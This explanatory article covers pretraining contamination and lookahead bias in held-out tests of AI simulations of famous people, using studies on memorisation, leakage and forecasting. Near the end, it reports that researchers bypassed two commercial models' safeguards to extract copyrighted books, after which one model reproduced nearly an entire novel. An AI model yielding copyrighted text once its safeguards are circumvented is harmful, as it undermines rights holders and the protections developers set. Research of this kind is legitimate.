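# Pretraining contamination in tests of AI models of historical and public people

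## What does a held-out-text test of a known person measure?

A persona simulation is a language model that answers or acts as one particular person would. That person, who may be living or dead, famous or obscure, is called the target person. For example, the CIA has built a chatbot that lets its analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). Visitors to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library in North Dakota can talk to an AI Roosevelt. At the library's opening in July 2026, Donald Trump asked it whether the Panama Canal was Roosevelt's greatest achievement, and it placed the canal among his proudest battles (Novak, 2026, *President Trump Chats With AI Teddy Roosevelt About the Panama Canal*).

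Nobody can check that reply with Roosevelt, so researchers test how faithful a simulation is by comparing it with things the person really said or wrote. They leave some of those words out of what they give the model, ask the simulation a question that the words answer, and compare its reply with them. The omitted words are the held-out text. If the person is famous, though, the model's training data may already include those words or accounts of them. Computer scientists call it contamination when training data contains test material or information that gives away the answers.

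### Building the simulation

In an invented case, a famous statesman of the 1880s refuses to sign a trade treaty that his cabinet has already approved, and resigns. He explains in a letter to his brother, "I gave the weavers my word, and I shall not ask them to hand it back." The letter appears in his collected works, biographers quote it, and amateur historians argue about it online. A researcher wants to know whether an AI model of the statesman can predict that passage.

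The simplest simulation uses a prompt containing only the statesman's name, the question and an instruction to answer as he would. Its score is the name-only baseline. Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) treat this prompt as a lower bound in *InterviewSim*, a test of simulated public figures, because the model can draw only on what it learned in training. A fuller prompt adds a biographical profile with the person's occupation, nationality and achievements. A prompt can also include samples of the person's own words. Li and colleagues either pasted in 100 to 1,000 earlier interview answers in date order or used retrieval, a search that picked out the 100 answers closest to each question. For the statesman, a question about the treaty would retrieve his earlier letters on tariffs.

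Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on material about the person. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Character-LLM* for Julius Caesar, Beethoven and seven other real or fictional characters. They had a second model expand a profile of each character, usually a Wikipedia page, into about 1,600 scripted scenes with dialogue and private thoughts. Then they trained a separate copy of a small open model on each character's scenes. They added "protective" scenes in which the character is baffled by questions from outside their world, such as a request to write computer code. These scenes taught the model to profess ignorance, which is different from removing the knowledge.

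All of these methods add material about the person, and none of them takes away what the model already had.

### Running the test

The researcher collects the statesman's texts, say 400 dated letters, then uses some to build the simulation and reserves the rest as the answer key. Li and colleagues split by date, using the oldest 80% of each person's interviews for building and the newest 20% for testing. Under that rule, the statesman's first 320 letters would be used for building, and the treaty letter, a late one, would be among the 80 reserved. A random split is weaker because two letters from the same week, making the same argument to different people, could be divided between building and testing. The researcher then turns the reserved passage into a question for the simulation ("Why will you not sign?") and scores the answer against what the statesman wrote.

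Du, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TwinVoice*, a standard set of tests for persona simulation, put the procedure into symbols. H stands for the history that the simulation receives, s for the question or other stimulus, r* for the person's real response, M for the model, and f for some measure of similarity:

Score = f(M(H, s), r*)

The formula makes the answer depend on H and s, but it has no separate term for the text M was pretrained on. Anything M learned about the statesman in pretraining therefore affects the score and looks like skill at using H.

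### What each score rewards

What the test measures depends heavily on f. In the multiple-choice version, Du and colleagues show the model four replies, one of them the person's own, so random guessing scores 25% on average. For social media users, the three wrong options are other people's real replies to similar posts. Suppose the researcher does the same for the statesman, using passages from other politicians' letters on the treaty. The model can then earn the same mark by recognising the passage, by knowing that he resigned and ruling out every option in favour of signing, or by working out from his earlier letters that he would put a promise first.

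In a rated-similarity test, the model answers in its own words, and a second language model, the judge, scores the answer from 1 to 5 for its similarity to the real one. Li and colleagues tell their judge to consider only meaning, while Du and colleagues also count logic and style. A simulation that explained the resignation by the promise to the weavers, but in flat modern English, would score very well on Li's scale and worse on Du's.

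The contradiction rate is the share of answers that conflict with established facts about the person. Li and colleagues have a model summarise the facts in the held-out interviews, and the judge then labels each answer as supported, neutral or contradictory. An answer can avoid contradiction by being vague. For example, "It was a grave decision, and I weighed it with care" conflicts with no facts about the statesman or anyone else.

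Personality match is an even coarser measure. Li and colleagues have the judge rate the real and the simulated answers as low, neutral or high on each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They count one point for each step of difference, divide the total by its maximum of ten, and subtract the result from one. A simulation that shows no personality, and so is rated neutral on every trait, always scores at least 50%, because it is never more than one step from the real person's rating on any trait.

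Some researchers skip the judge and measure how well the model predicts the person's exact words. *Point of Order* (2025), a study of simulated speakers at civic meetings, uses perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words the speaker used. This score is especially exposed to verbatim memorization, the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. A model that had memorized the treaty letter would give high probability to nearly every word of it, so its perplexity would be very low.

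The last group of scores measures how often people can pick out the real answer. An early example, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then put ten questions to both Dennett and the model. Participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from among four written by the model. Experts on his work succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% the researchers had expected. Ordinary participants scored near chance. Dennett wrote his answers for the experiment, so no model could have been trained on them beforehand, but his books had already set out many of the views behind them.

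This score depends heavily on who is judging, and it reflects plausibility at least as much as accuracy. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* as the original panellists. A cross-section of 948 people from British society rated the imitations as more authentic than the panellists' real answers. The gap was about two thirds of a standard deviation when people saw one answer at a time, and much smaller when they saw both together. The raters did take the speaker into account, since they found real answers less authentic when the researchers attached the wrong speaker's name. Yet about half of the imitations differed in content from the real answers, and how authentic an answer seemed was almost unrelated to whether it matched. This suggests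 that a simulated politician could convince the public while giving entirely the wrong reasons for the real person's actions.

### Held out of what?

The word "held-out" comes from ordinary machine learning, where the researcher controls all the training data and can set some of it aside. Researchers usually lack that control over large language models. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of collected text, typically by guessing the next word and adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, after its mistakes. Developers then train it further on smaller, more specific datasets, as Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) explain in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*. A researcher who simulates the statesman can keep the treaty letter out of the prompt, the store of letters that retrieval searches, and any fine-tuning data. But the researcher usually cannot keep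 it out of pretraining, which another company finished months or years earlier.

The letter could have entered pretraining data in many ways. Pretraining collections draw on billions of archived web pages, Wikipedia and digitised books. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text for training models, includes over 130,000 books digitised by the Library of Congress and the English public-domain titles of Project Gutenberg, a free online library. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) contains 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, released for the same purpose. Collected works issued by an American publisher in 1905 are the kind of book these projects gather, because the copyright has expired.

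It is usually impossible to tell from a commercial model's documentation whether the model was trained on a particular edition. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, makers of closed models tend to share the size of the training data, its main sources and a knowledge cutoff (the date after which they say the data is thin or absent), but keep the detailed composition private.

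One part of Du and colleagues' test shows how easily text can be "held-out" in one sense but not the other. It asks models to speak as characters from eight novels from Project Gutenberg. Models did better on this part than on social media posts or private chats. Pretraining on the novels may be one reason, but the questions from the novels also had a different kind of wrong option, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

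In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) sort contamination by the remedy that each type defeats, and conclude that a private test set prevents only leaks of the test items themselves. If the researcher writes the items from public documents, they regard the test as contaminated from the moment it is created. The test of the statesman is contaminated in this way, because the answer to the researcher's question about the treaty has been in print for a century, even if the question is new and has never left the laboratory. The paper also describes contamination during the test itself, which could happen here if the simulation has web access and looks the letter up.

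### Four things the model may have read

In this field, a model has "read" a text if the text was in its training data. For the treaty letter, that can mean very different things, and each affects the scores differently.

The training data may include the passage itself, in the collected works or in a biography that quotes it. If the model memorised the words, every score above improves, perplexity most directly. But training on a passage does not guarantee memorisation, and a passage that occurs once in a huge collection may have little effect on the model.

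The model may have read a paraphrase of the held-out text, such as a biographer's sentence that the person felt bound by his promise to the weavers. A paraphrase like this preserves the person's reason, and multiple-choice and similarity scores mostly depend on the reason rather than the wording. The usual check for contamination, a search for strings of words that the test and the training data share, also misses paraphrases. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4, which was a far stronger model at the time.

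Or the model may have read only a report of the decision, such as an encyclopedia line stating that he resigned rather than sign the treaty. It then has outcome knowledge, meaning that it knows what he did but has stored none of his words. It still has to supply the motive, but it can rule out half the options in a multiple-choice test, and its simulation won't say that he signed. This case is the closest match to Angulo and colleagues' scheme. It corresponds to what they call temporal contamination, where a model trained on text from after the event recalls the answer to a task that looks like prediction.

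Finally, the model may have read commentary on the statesman's character, such as a historian's remark that he would forgive a lie sooner than a broken promise. The remark mentions neither the treaty nor the letter, but a model can still combine it with the question to arrive at the right reason. This looks much like what a persona simulation is supposed to do. However, the historian may have formed that judgement by reading the treaty letter. If so, information from the held-out text has reached the model as a description of character, and comparing wording will not detect it. Angulo and colleagues hold that prior access counts as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score by a route other than the ability its developers claim for it. Whether commentary on character counts as contamination therefore depends on what the researcher says the simulation can do.

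### A person nobody wrote about

Suppose instead that the letter's author was one of the weavers, that she left 400 letters in a trunk, and that no one has published anything by or about her. The model has then done none of the four kinds of prior reading, and it can infer almost nothing from her name. Models may not know even people of modest distinction. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that only about one model in eight recognises a gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The others mostly answer "unknown", and some make up a biography.

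The closest real counterpart to the trunk of letters is the ten years of private messages that a volunteer gave Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) for *Individual Turing Test*. They simulated the volunteer using fine-tuning, retrieval and combinations of the two, then asked judges to rank the volunteer's real answers among the simulated ones. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred some of the simulations to the real answers. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real answers first. The study is small, with one volunteer and twelve judges, but it shows that an imitation can seem human to strangers and still fail with people who know the original.

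Tests of private people can also show how much the personal material contributes, because it is nearly all the model has. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) reports that an MIT-led team interviewed 54 people and had models predict their answers about situations the interviews had not covered. GPT-4o got 39.8% right without a person's interview and 63.1% with it. The best model reached 68.6%. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they agreed with their own earlier answers 85.7% of the time, so the realistic ceiling for a model is well below 100%. A test of the statesman has no such measured ceiling, because no one can ask him the treaty question a second time.

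Even a private person's score needs a baseline, because a model can predict some answers from what people have in common. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes simulations of private survey participants, and InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026) gives the figures. With about 128,000 characters of data on each of 1,784 participants, GPT-4.1 reached an accuracy of 0.748 on new questions. It reached 0.734 with no personal data, and random answers scored 0.629. Nearly all of its lead over random answering therefore came from what it knew about people in general. For the unpublished weaver, a prompt without her letters measures only this general knowledge, but the same prompt with the statesman's name also measures what the model has read about him.

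## When does prior reading make such a score misleading?

Whether prior reading makes a score misleading depends on what the researcher claims to have measured. Angulo and colleagues give the example of two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. Their scores don't help an examiner who wants to know which student can reason, but an examiner who only needs the same questions answered correctly tomorrow can choose either.

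Developers and researchers make at least four claims about persona simulations: that the system knows the person's record, that it can speak plausibly as the person, that it can predict what the person will do next, and that the same method would work on someone the model has never read about. What the model read about the person in pretraining can be legitimate support for one of these claims but a flaw in the test of another.

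### Four claims from one score

Suppose the simulation of the statesman scores 70% on his 80 reserved letters, and that the model's pretraining data included his collected works.

If the claim is that the system knows the statesman's record, having read the treaty letter helps qualify it, as it would a biographer. The score can still mislead if the model knows the tested letters much better than the rest of the record, perhaps because anthologies reprint them. *ConStat* (2024), a method for detecting contamination from a model's scores, defines contamination as test performance that is inflated and does not carry over to the real task. By that definition, the statesman's test is sound for this purpose if the model knows his other letters equally well. The score can also lead a researcher to credit the wrong component. If the model already knew the letters, the retrieval store may have added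 nothing, in which case an archive that buys the system for a less famous person will get a much worse product.

If the claim is that the simulation speaks plausibly as the statesman, reading his letters is ordinary preparation, as it would be for an actor. But the model has read about his whole life, so the simulation may speak from the wrong point in it. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) cites role-play studies in which characters revealed knowledge from after the moment they were supposed to be speaking in. If the simulation is set on the eve of the cabinet vote and the statesman alludes to his later resignation, the model's reading has made the imitation worse. Recitation can also make the simulation seem better than it is. If the model repeats the treaty letter from memory, raters are judging the statesman's own prose, and they learn little about how the simulation would sound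 on a question he never answered.

A model meant to predict a person's next decision can fairly use everything written before that decision, and the more the better. The CIA analysts who question virtual presidents presumably want the model to have read about each leader up to the day they ask. The score becomes misleading when the model is tested on decisions whose results it has already read about. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, found that ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation were comparable to existing benchmarks when it forecast past periods as if they were still to come. The forecasts they collected in real time were largely inaccurate and stale.

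*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes a close parallel in medicine, a study that predicted hypertension partly from whether patients took drugs for it. That information belongs in a summary of a patient's record, but a prediction of the diagnosis that relies on it is of little use. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that researchers have to use knowledge of the subject to decide, case by case, which information is legitimate.

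The most demanding claim is that the method would work on an unknown person. For this claim, any reading about the target person is a fault, even if all of it predates the letter in question. Only general reading, about how people think and how politicians write, is legitimate. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but tested its model on further samples from patients already in the training data. They count this as leakage because the test cases do not come from the population the claim is about.

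A test on famous people has the same defect if its conclusion concerns everyone. Li and colleagues conclude, from 1,000 public personalities, that the content of a simulation's answers is better when the model is given real interview data than when it is given a biographical profile or only a name. That is good evidence about public personalities. For the unpublished weaver, the gain from her letters could be larger, because the model has no other information about her. It could also be smaller, because a celebrity's old interview may prompt the model to recall newer ones, and it has none of hers to recall.

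### A definition of lookahead bias

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, give the prediction claim an exact condition. A researcher wants to predict an outcome, Y, from a text, X, using only an allowed body of information, I, which usually means everything known up to the moment of prediction. Let μ be the best prediction that anyone could make from X and I. Then:

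Y = μ(X, I) + ε

Here ε is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted from the allowed information. Nothing in X or I can be correlated with ε, because the best prediction would already have used it. If a model's predictions do vary with ε, they must draw on something outside I. Sarkar and Vafa define lookahead bias as this case:

Cov(model's prediction, ε) ≠ 0

For example, suppose ten politicians have been overruled by their cabinets, and the best-informed observer would have given each a 30% chance of resigning. Three resign. Counting resignation as 1 and staying as 0, ε is 0.7 for each politician who resigned and −0.3 for each who stayed. A forecaster who always says 30% has zero covariance with ε. A model that gives 90% to the three who resigned and 10% to the seven who stayed has a covariance of about 0.17. Insight into character cannot explain this covariance, because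 the 30% already included all the available insight.

With real politicians, nobody knows that the best available estimate was 30%. A model that predicts better than contemporary observers may be a better judge of character than they were, or its training data may have included the outcome.

Sarkar and Vafa's equation works for any choice of I, so it can express the other claims. For the claim about the statesman's record, I contains everything ever written about him, including the treaty letter, so the answer is allowed information and nothing can leak. For the claim about an unknown person, I contains the supplied letters and general knowledge, but no biographies. Most disagreements over whether a simulation is contaminated are about what belongs in I, which researchers seldom write down.

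### When hindsight chose the texts

Sarkar and Vafa point out that training a model only on text written before the decision is not enough to remove lookahead bias if somebody chose the texts with knowledge of what happened later. In their example, small and large firms are equally likely to have a bad quarter, but small firms are more likely to close because of one. If a model's pretraining data consists of news about firms that survived, it will contain too many successful small firms. The model will then overestimate how well small firms do, even if every article predates the forecast period.

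Historical letters are filtered in a similar way, because what happened to their writers affects which papers survive. Knowlton (2021), a librarian at Princeton, explains in *Why Are Some Sources Archived and Others Not?* that when academic libraries began collecting historical papers in the early twentieth century, they favoured diplomatic, military and intellectual history and the papers of "great men". Papers that stayed outside archives were more likely to burn, rot or end up in the rubbish. Libraries and publishers then choose which archives to digitise based partly on demand and profit, so fame can affect the selection again.

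Zora Neale Hurston, now among the most acclaimed Black American novelists, died in a welfare facility, and a janitor there was burning her papers when a friend rescued them. *Placing Papers Update*, a study of the market for American authors' papers, tells her story. It also reports that by July 2022, archives had acquired the papers of 85% of white authors, 77% of Black authors and 43% of Latino authors among writers born after 1900 who appear in the standard Norton anthologies. Many of these writers are still alive, so the figures do not measure permanent loss, but they show that collectors choose unevenly even among writers successful enough to be in an anthology.

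The effect on a persona simulation can be large. Suppose 100 politicians of the 1880s all wrote to their families about the importance of keeping a promise. Ten of them later resigned over one and became famous for it. Libraries kept the papers of all ten, but of only ten of the other 90. A model trained on the surviving letters would learn that half of the men who wrote this way went on to resign, when the true share was one in ten. It would seem good at judging the character of these ten, even though it had read nothing written after they resigned. This bias is hard to measure in real archives because most of the letters that would reveal it are gone.

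People also choose which of their own papers to keep. Knowlton notes that President Lyndon Johnson kept nearly everything, including material that incriminated him in an affair, while the poet T. S. Eliot burned the letters he received from his confidante Emily Hale. A held-out test on Johnson's papers therefore covers a much wider range of his conduct than a test on Eliot's papers could.

### Testing with things nobody could have known

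Because the best possible prediction is usually unknown, Sarkar and Vafa looked for outcomes that were plainly unpredictable. If a model gets those right, it must have outside information.

Their first test used earnings calls, in which a company's executives present its results to investors. They randomly sampled 1,000 calls from September to November 2019 and gave the first 2,000 characters of each speech to Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose training data extended past 2020. In the prompt, they named the firm and the date, told the model to consider only information up to the call, and asked for the firm's risks in 2020. The model mentioned "COVID-19" in 6.8% of its forecasts, although that name did not exist when the calls took place.

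In a control, they asked the model for 2019 risks based on calls held in late 2018. The words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of those forecasts, compared with 8.0% of the forecasts for 2020. When they added "supply chain" to the list of phrases, the shares were 19.7% and 26.6%. An analyst in 2019 could have worried about supply chains without knowing the future, so a single mention doesn't prove that the model used later knowledge. But the higher share for 2020 suggests that the model's knowledge of the pandemic also affected forecasts that never named it.

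The second test was closer to persona simulation because it concerned individual people. Sarkar and Vafa collected 732 races for the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022. For each race, they gave Llama 2 the names of the two leading candidates and their biographies from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, and told it to use only information from before election day. In races with margins of 0.5% to 2%, it picked the winner 70 to 80% of the time. Political scientists often treat the results of such close races as random. If they are, no method limited to pre-election information should do much better than 50%.

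Sarkar and Vafa do not report using versions of the biographies saved before each election. A biography updated afterwards might have revealed the winner, leaking the answer through the prompt instead of through pretraining. The earnings-call test avoids this problem because the 2019 speeches could not have contained the word "COVID-19". It is therefore stronger evidence about pretraining, although its percentage is smaller.

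Sarkar and Vafa stress that both tests are one-sided. A positive result proves leakage if the event was unpredictable, but a negative result does not rule it out. The 93% of forecasts without "COVID-19" came from the same model, and its knowledge of the pandemic may have shaped them in ways that no word search would find.

The same holds for the statesman. Suppose his reserved letter mentions a storm that delayed the mail boat that morning. If the simulation, given only his earlier letters, mentions the storm, the model has read about that day. If the simulation doesn't mention it, the model may still have read about the resignation, the promise and the weavers, which are the subject of the test.

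A model's scores before and after its knowledge cutoff may differ because one period was harder to predict, so the inflation result may not reflect memory alone.

### What a score of 70% can mean

Some simple arithmetic shows how much recall can hide. Let r be the share of test items that the model answers from memory, and assume that it gets all of those right. Let g be its accuracy on the rest. Then:

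score = r + (1 − r)g

If the statesman's simulation scores 70%, it may have recalled nothing and answered 70% of the questions correctly by reasoning from his other letters (r = 0, g = 0.7). Or it may have recalled half the answers and got only 40% of the others right (r = 0.5, g = 0.4), since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 is also 0.7. On a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing earns 25%, the range of possibilities is wide:

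| Share recalled (r) | Accuracy on the rest (g) | One way this could happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | The model predicts well from his other letters |
| 40% | 50% | It knows what he decided, rules out two options and guesses between the others |
| 50% | 40% | It is somewhat better than guessing |
| 60% | 25% | It guesses |
| 70% | 0% | It is wrong about everything it did not recall |

The fourth row is the most awkward for a researcher who wants to report 70% as a success, because it describes a system that has memorized 60% of the answers and otherwise has no ability to predict the statesman. The second row is a case of outcome knowledge.

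Comparisons between systems have the same problem. If a newer model raises the score to 76%, it may judge character better, with g rising from 0.4 to 0.52 while r stays at 0.5. It may instead have trained on more books, with r rising from 0.5 to 0.6 while g stays at 0.4.

The formula also favors the researcher by assuming that the recalled letters are as difficult as the others. But a model probably recalls the famous letters, which may be unusually dramatic or unusually typical of him. If so, its accuracy on obscure letters is a poor guide to how well it would have done on the famous ones if it had not read them.

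### Whether the skill can be recovered

If r were known, g could be calculated from the score. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that the difficulty is more fundamental, because a model's forecasting skill cannot be identified once the model has seen the outcomes. In econometrics, a quantity is not identified if different values of it would produce exactly the same observations, so collecting more observations does not help.

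Lopez-Lira and colleagues compare the real model, trained on everything, with an imaginary one that the same training process would have produced from text written up to some date t. Researchers want to know what the imaginary model would have answered but can only question the real one. They often try to get around this with an instruction such as "use only information from before 1885". Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the real model's answers to such prompts are compatible with every possible answer from the imaginary model.

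Suppose that the real model, told to forget everything after the cabinet vote, correctly predicts that the statesman will resign. It may have followed the instruction and reasoned from his character, or it may have recalled the resignation from its training data. A wrong prediction is just as hard to interpret. The model may have made a mistake without recalling the outcome, or it may have recalled the resignation and imitated what people expected at the time. Such imitation is a particular concern in persona simulations, because their prompts ask the model to imitate someone.

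Evidence that models have seen such outcomes is easy to find for economic data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for economic figures, giving only the name and date of each. Its average error on the US unemployment rate was 0.03 percentage points for months before its knowledge cutoff and 0.26 for months after it.

The proof holds only if no further assumptions are made, so how much it matters in practice depends on which assumptions a researcher can defend. If the model can state the answers to 30% of the items when asked directly, then r is probably at least 0.3. With a score of 70%, g can then be at most 57%. Lopez-Lira and colleagues emphasise that any test of memory gives only a lower bound on what a model has stored, because a different prompt might bring out more. A lower bound on r gives an upper bound on g, so a memory test can weaken a claim of skill but cannot confirm it.

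Even if we knew r exactly, we would still be very uncertain how well the model would score without recall. With r = 0.5 and g = 0.4, the data don't show how the model would have done on the recalled half if it had never read the answers. It might have got that whole half wrong or that whole half right, so its overall score without recall could have been anything from 20% to 70%.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, partly address this problem by measuring recall separately and checking whether accuracy rises with it. They give a model a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. The prompt contains no news, so a confident answer has to come from training. On 29 July 2020, Kodak's shares rose about 318% during the day, following news of a government loan.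 Meta's Llama 3.3 gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 for that date.

Gao and colleagues then had the model forecast returns from news headlines and found that its forecasts were better for the companies and dates it recalled confidently. When the model rated a headline one step more favorably, the next-day return was 0.21% higher, and this effect grew by about a third with each standard deviation of recall. The link between recall and accuracy disappeared for dates after the model's training data ended. This shows that memory contributes to the forecasts, but the test does not identify which individual forecasts are free of memory's influence, and it is one-sided, like Sarkar and Vafa's.

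The method would be harder to use on a person. A company's name and a date give a model very little to reason from, so a confident answer points to memory. But the statesman's name lets the model draw on everything it has read about his character. If the model says, with no letters in the prompt, that he refused to sign the treaty, it may be recalling the event or inferring it from his reputation for keeping promises, and the name-only baseline cannot separate the two.

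### The no-leakage condition

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, ask when a score on a sample of texts is a fair estimate of performance on the wider population that a researcher cares about. Their answer is a condition that they call no training leakage. For each text, they compare the probability that it was in the training data, given that the researcher chose it for the test, with the probability before that choice was known:

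leakage term = P(in training | chosen for the test) / P(in training) − 1

The condition holds if the term is zero, which is the case when choosing a text gives no information about whether the model has read it. It also holds if the term is unrelated to how well the model does. Ludwig and colleagues compare a violation of the condition to omitted variable bias, in which an unmeasured factor produces an apparent effect.

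Suppose that 1,000 of the statesman's letters survive, 400 of them in print, and that the model has read every printed letter and none of the others. A letter picked at random has a 40% chance of being in the training data, but a printed letter is certain to be, so the leakage term for a test on the printed letters is 1/0.4 − 1 = 1.5. If the simulation scores 70% on printed letters and 40% on unprinted ones, its average over all 1,000 is 52%, and a researcher who reports 70% as its overall score overstates it by 18 points.

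Whether a test meets the condition depends on which population the researcher has in mind. Ludwig and colleagues give the example of a random sample from a known collection, which they argue has no leakage because the random draw is independent of what the developer trained on. A researcher who drew 80 letters at random from the 400 in print would therefore meet the condition. The resulting score would accurately estimate performance on the printed letters, all of which were in the model's training data. It would support a claim about his record, but not one about decisions he has yet to make or about people whose letters nobody has printed.

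A researcher who tests every letter in a collection also meets the condition, but Ludwig and colleagues note that this test supports only descriptive conclusions about that collection.

Ludwig and colleagues found signs of leakage in the kind of data that social scientists use. Given the first half of descriptions of bills introduced in the US Congress, GPT-4o completed 344 of them word for word. It also predicted whether bills would pass the House with 91.2% accuracy, which they attribute to its training. This accuracy is weaker evidence of leakage, because only 7.4% of the bills passed, so answering "no" every time would have scored 92.6%.

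Ludwig and colleagues also accept confidential documents as safe if the researcher can show they were never public. The weaver's trunk of letters would qualify. A newly discovered private letter from the statesman could still give a misleading score, even though it seems to qualify because no model was trained on it. If the letter explains why he is about to resign, a model trained on any biography of him will already have been trained on the fact that he did.

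Lopez-Lira and colleagues disagree with them on this point, arguing that later information can affect a model's answers even when the test text was never in the training data, because the model has learned the outcome from other texts. For a living politician, a researcher can avoid both kinds of leakage by waiting for a decision made after the model's release. For the statesman, the nearest equivalent is a model trained only on text from before he resigned, though it still matters who chose that text.

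## How much do models remember about famous and obscure people?

A model may have memorized one of a statesman's letters but retained only the gist of ten others and nothing of the rest. Researchers have studied this unevenness mainly with novels, because a novel has a fixed text to check against and some novels are far more famous than others.

### Guessing the missing name

An early study, *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023), investigated which books OpenAI's models had been trained on. GPT-4 was new at the time, and OpenAI did not disclose its training data. The researchers drew 100 short passages from each of 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. Each passage contained one character's name and no other names. They hid the name and asked the model to supply it, a task they called name cloze. In one passage, a man and his family carry seed-yams, hoes and machetes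 to their farm after two or three heavy rains. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo", the hero of Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*.

The passage alone gives almost no clue to the missing name, so a high score suggests that the model memorized the novel. One of the researchers tried the task and got every answer wrong, and always guessing "Mary", the most common name, would have scored 0.6%. GPT-4 got 98% of the names right in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% in the first *Harry Potter* and 57% in *1984*. But it averaged only 24% on novels from before 1923, 3.3% on later bestsellers, 2.6% on Pulitzer Prize nominees and 1.7% on novels by Black authors.

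Chang and colleagues took ten-word strings from each book and counted how often they appeared on the web and in two large text collections. For books published before 1928, GPT-4's accuracy was closely correlated with the count (rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match). For later books the correlation was weaker, at 0.21 to 0.41. Many of the matches for books in copyright came from reviews, study guides and pages of quotations, so a passage can appear in a model's training data many times even if nobody has posted the whole book. Chang and colleagues think a book's popularity may explain both how often its text is copied and how well models remember it.

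They then gave GPT-4 two tasks that literary scholars might want done. The first was to estimate a novel's year of publication from a 250-word passage. GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.6 years for the 10% of books it had memorized best and 14.5 years for the 10% it had memorized least. ChatGPT's errors were 3.3 and 29.8 years. Testing GPT-4 only on famous novels would have suggested that it could date almost any novel to within a year.

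The other task was to estimate how much time passes in the scene. GPT-4's estimates correlated better with human ones for the best-memorized books (0.50) than for the least memorized (0.27), but the difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers compared the top and bottom fifths of books instead of tenths. A model that recognises *Pride and Prejudice* can recall its date, but it has to work out the length of a scene from the text. Similarly, memory should help a simulation of the statesman much more with "Will you sign the treaty?" than with a question about how he would comfort a particular friend, unless a biographer has described the occasion.

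Michel, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, found that memory made little difference when a model identified who was speaking each line in a novel. They gave whole chapters to Llama-3 8b, a fairly small open model, and it got 90.6% right on 22 novels, compared with 78.5% for the best earlier system. To separate memory from reading, they changed the speaker's name in a passage and checked whether the model answered with the new name or the original one. The model's accuracy on a novel was barely correlated with how often it gave the original name (0.09) but more strongly correlated with how often it gave the new one (0.52). The chapters contained the evidence the model needed, which suggests that a persona test is safer when the supplied letters contain the answer.

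The study also shows a limitation of name cloze. Llama-3 8b scored zero on *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, where GPT-4 had scored 42%, and zero on 12 of the other 27 novels. Some of the novels that seemed unmemorized are in common training collections, so a low score does not show that a model was not trained on a book.

Chang and colleagues also found that when GPT-4 guessed a character's name wrongly, it was more likely to pick a character from another book it had memorized than from one it had not. A simulation of the unpublished weaver could similarly give her, wrongly, the opinions of better-documented women of her time.

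### How much text comes back

Name cloze tests whether a model can supply a single word, but more recent studies have recovered whole chapters and books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 models had memorized some books about ten times as heavily as the researchers' worst-case estimates. The researchers could rebuild a highly memorized book from one short opening passage.

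Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text, but these do not always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book and Grok 3 70.3%. The researchers bypassed the safeguards of the other two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reproduced 95.8% of the book, but GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4.0% because it refused to continue after the first chapter.

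Most of their other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, even though they had mainly chosen books that Llama was known to memorize heavily. They recovered nothing from any of the four models for *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, or for a control novel published in July 2025, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Recall of a whole book therefore seems rare. But a small percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which is about 3,700 words.

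GPT-4.1 reproduced no long passage of *A Game of Thrones*, but it wrote new prose in which the book's characters met its monsters in a snowy clearing. Ahmed and colleagues found that original-looking text from all four models often copied plots, themes and names. A search for copied sentences would miss this outcome knowledge.

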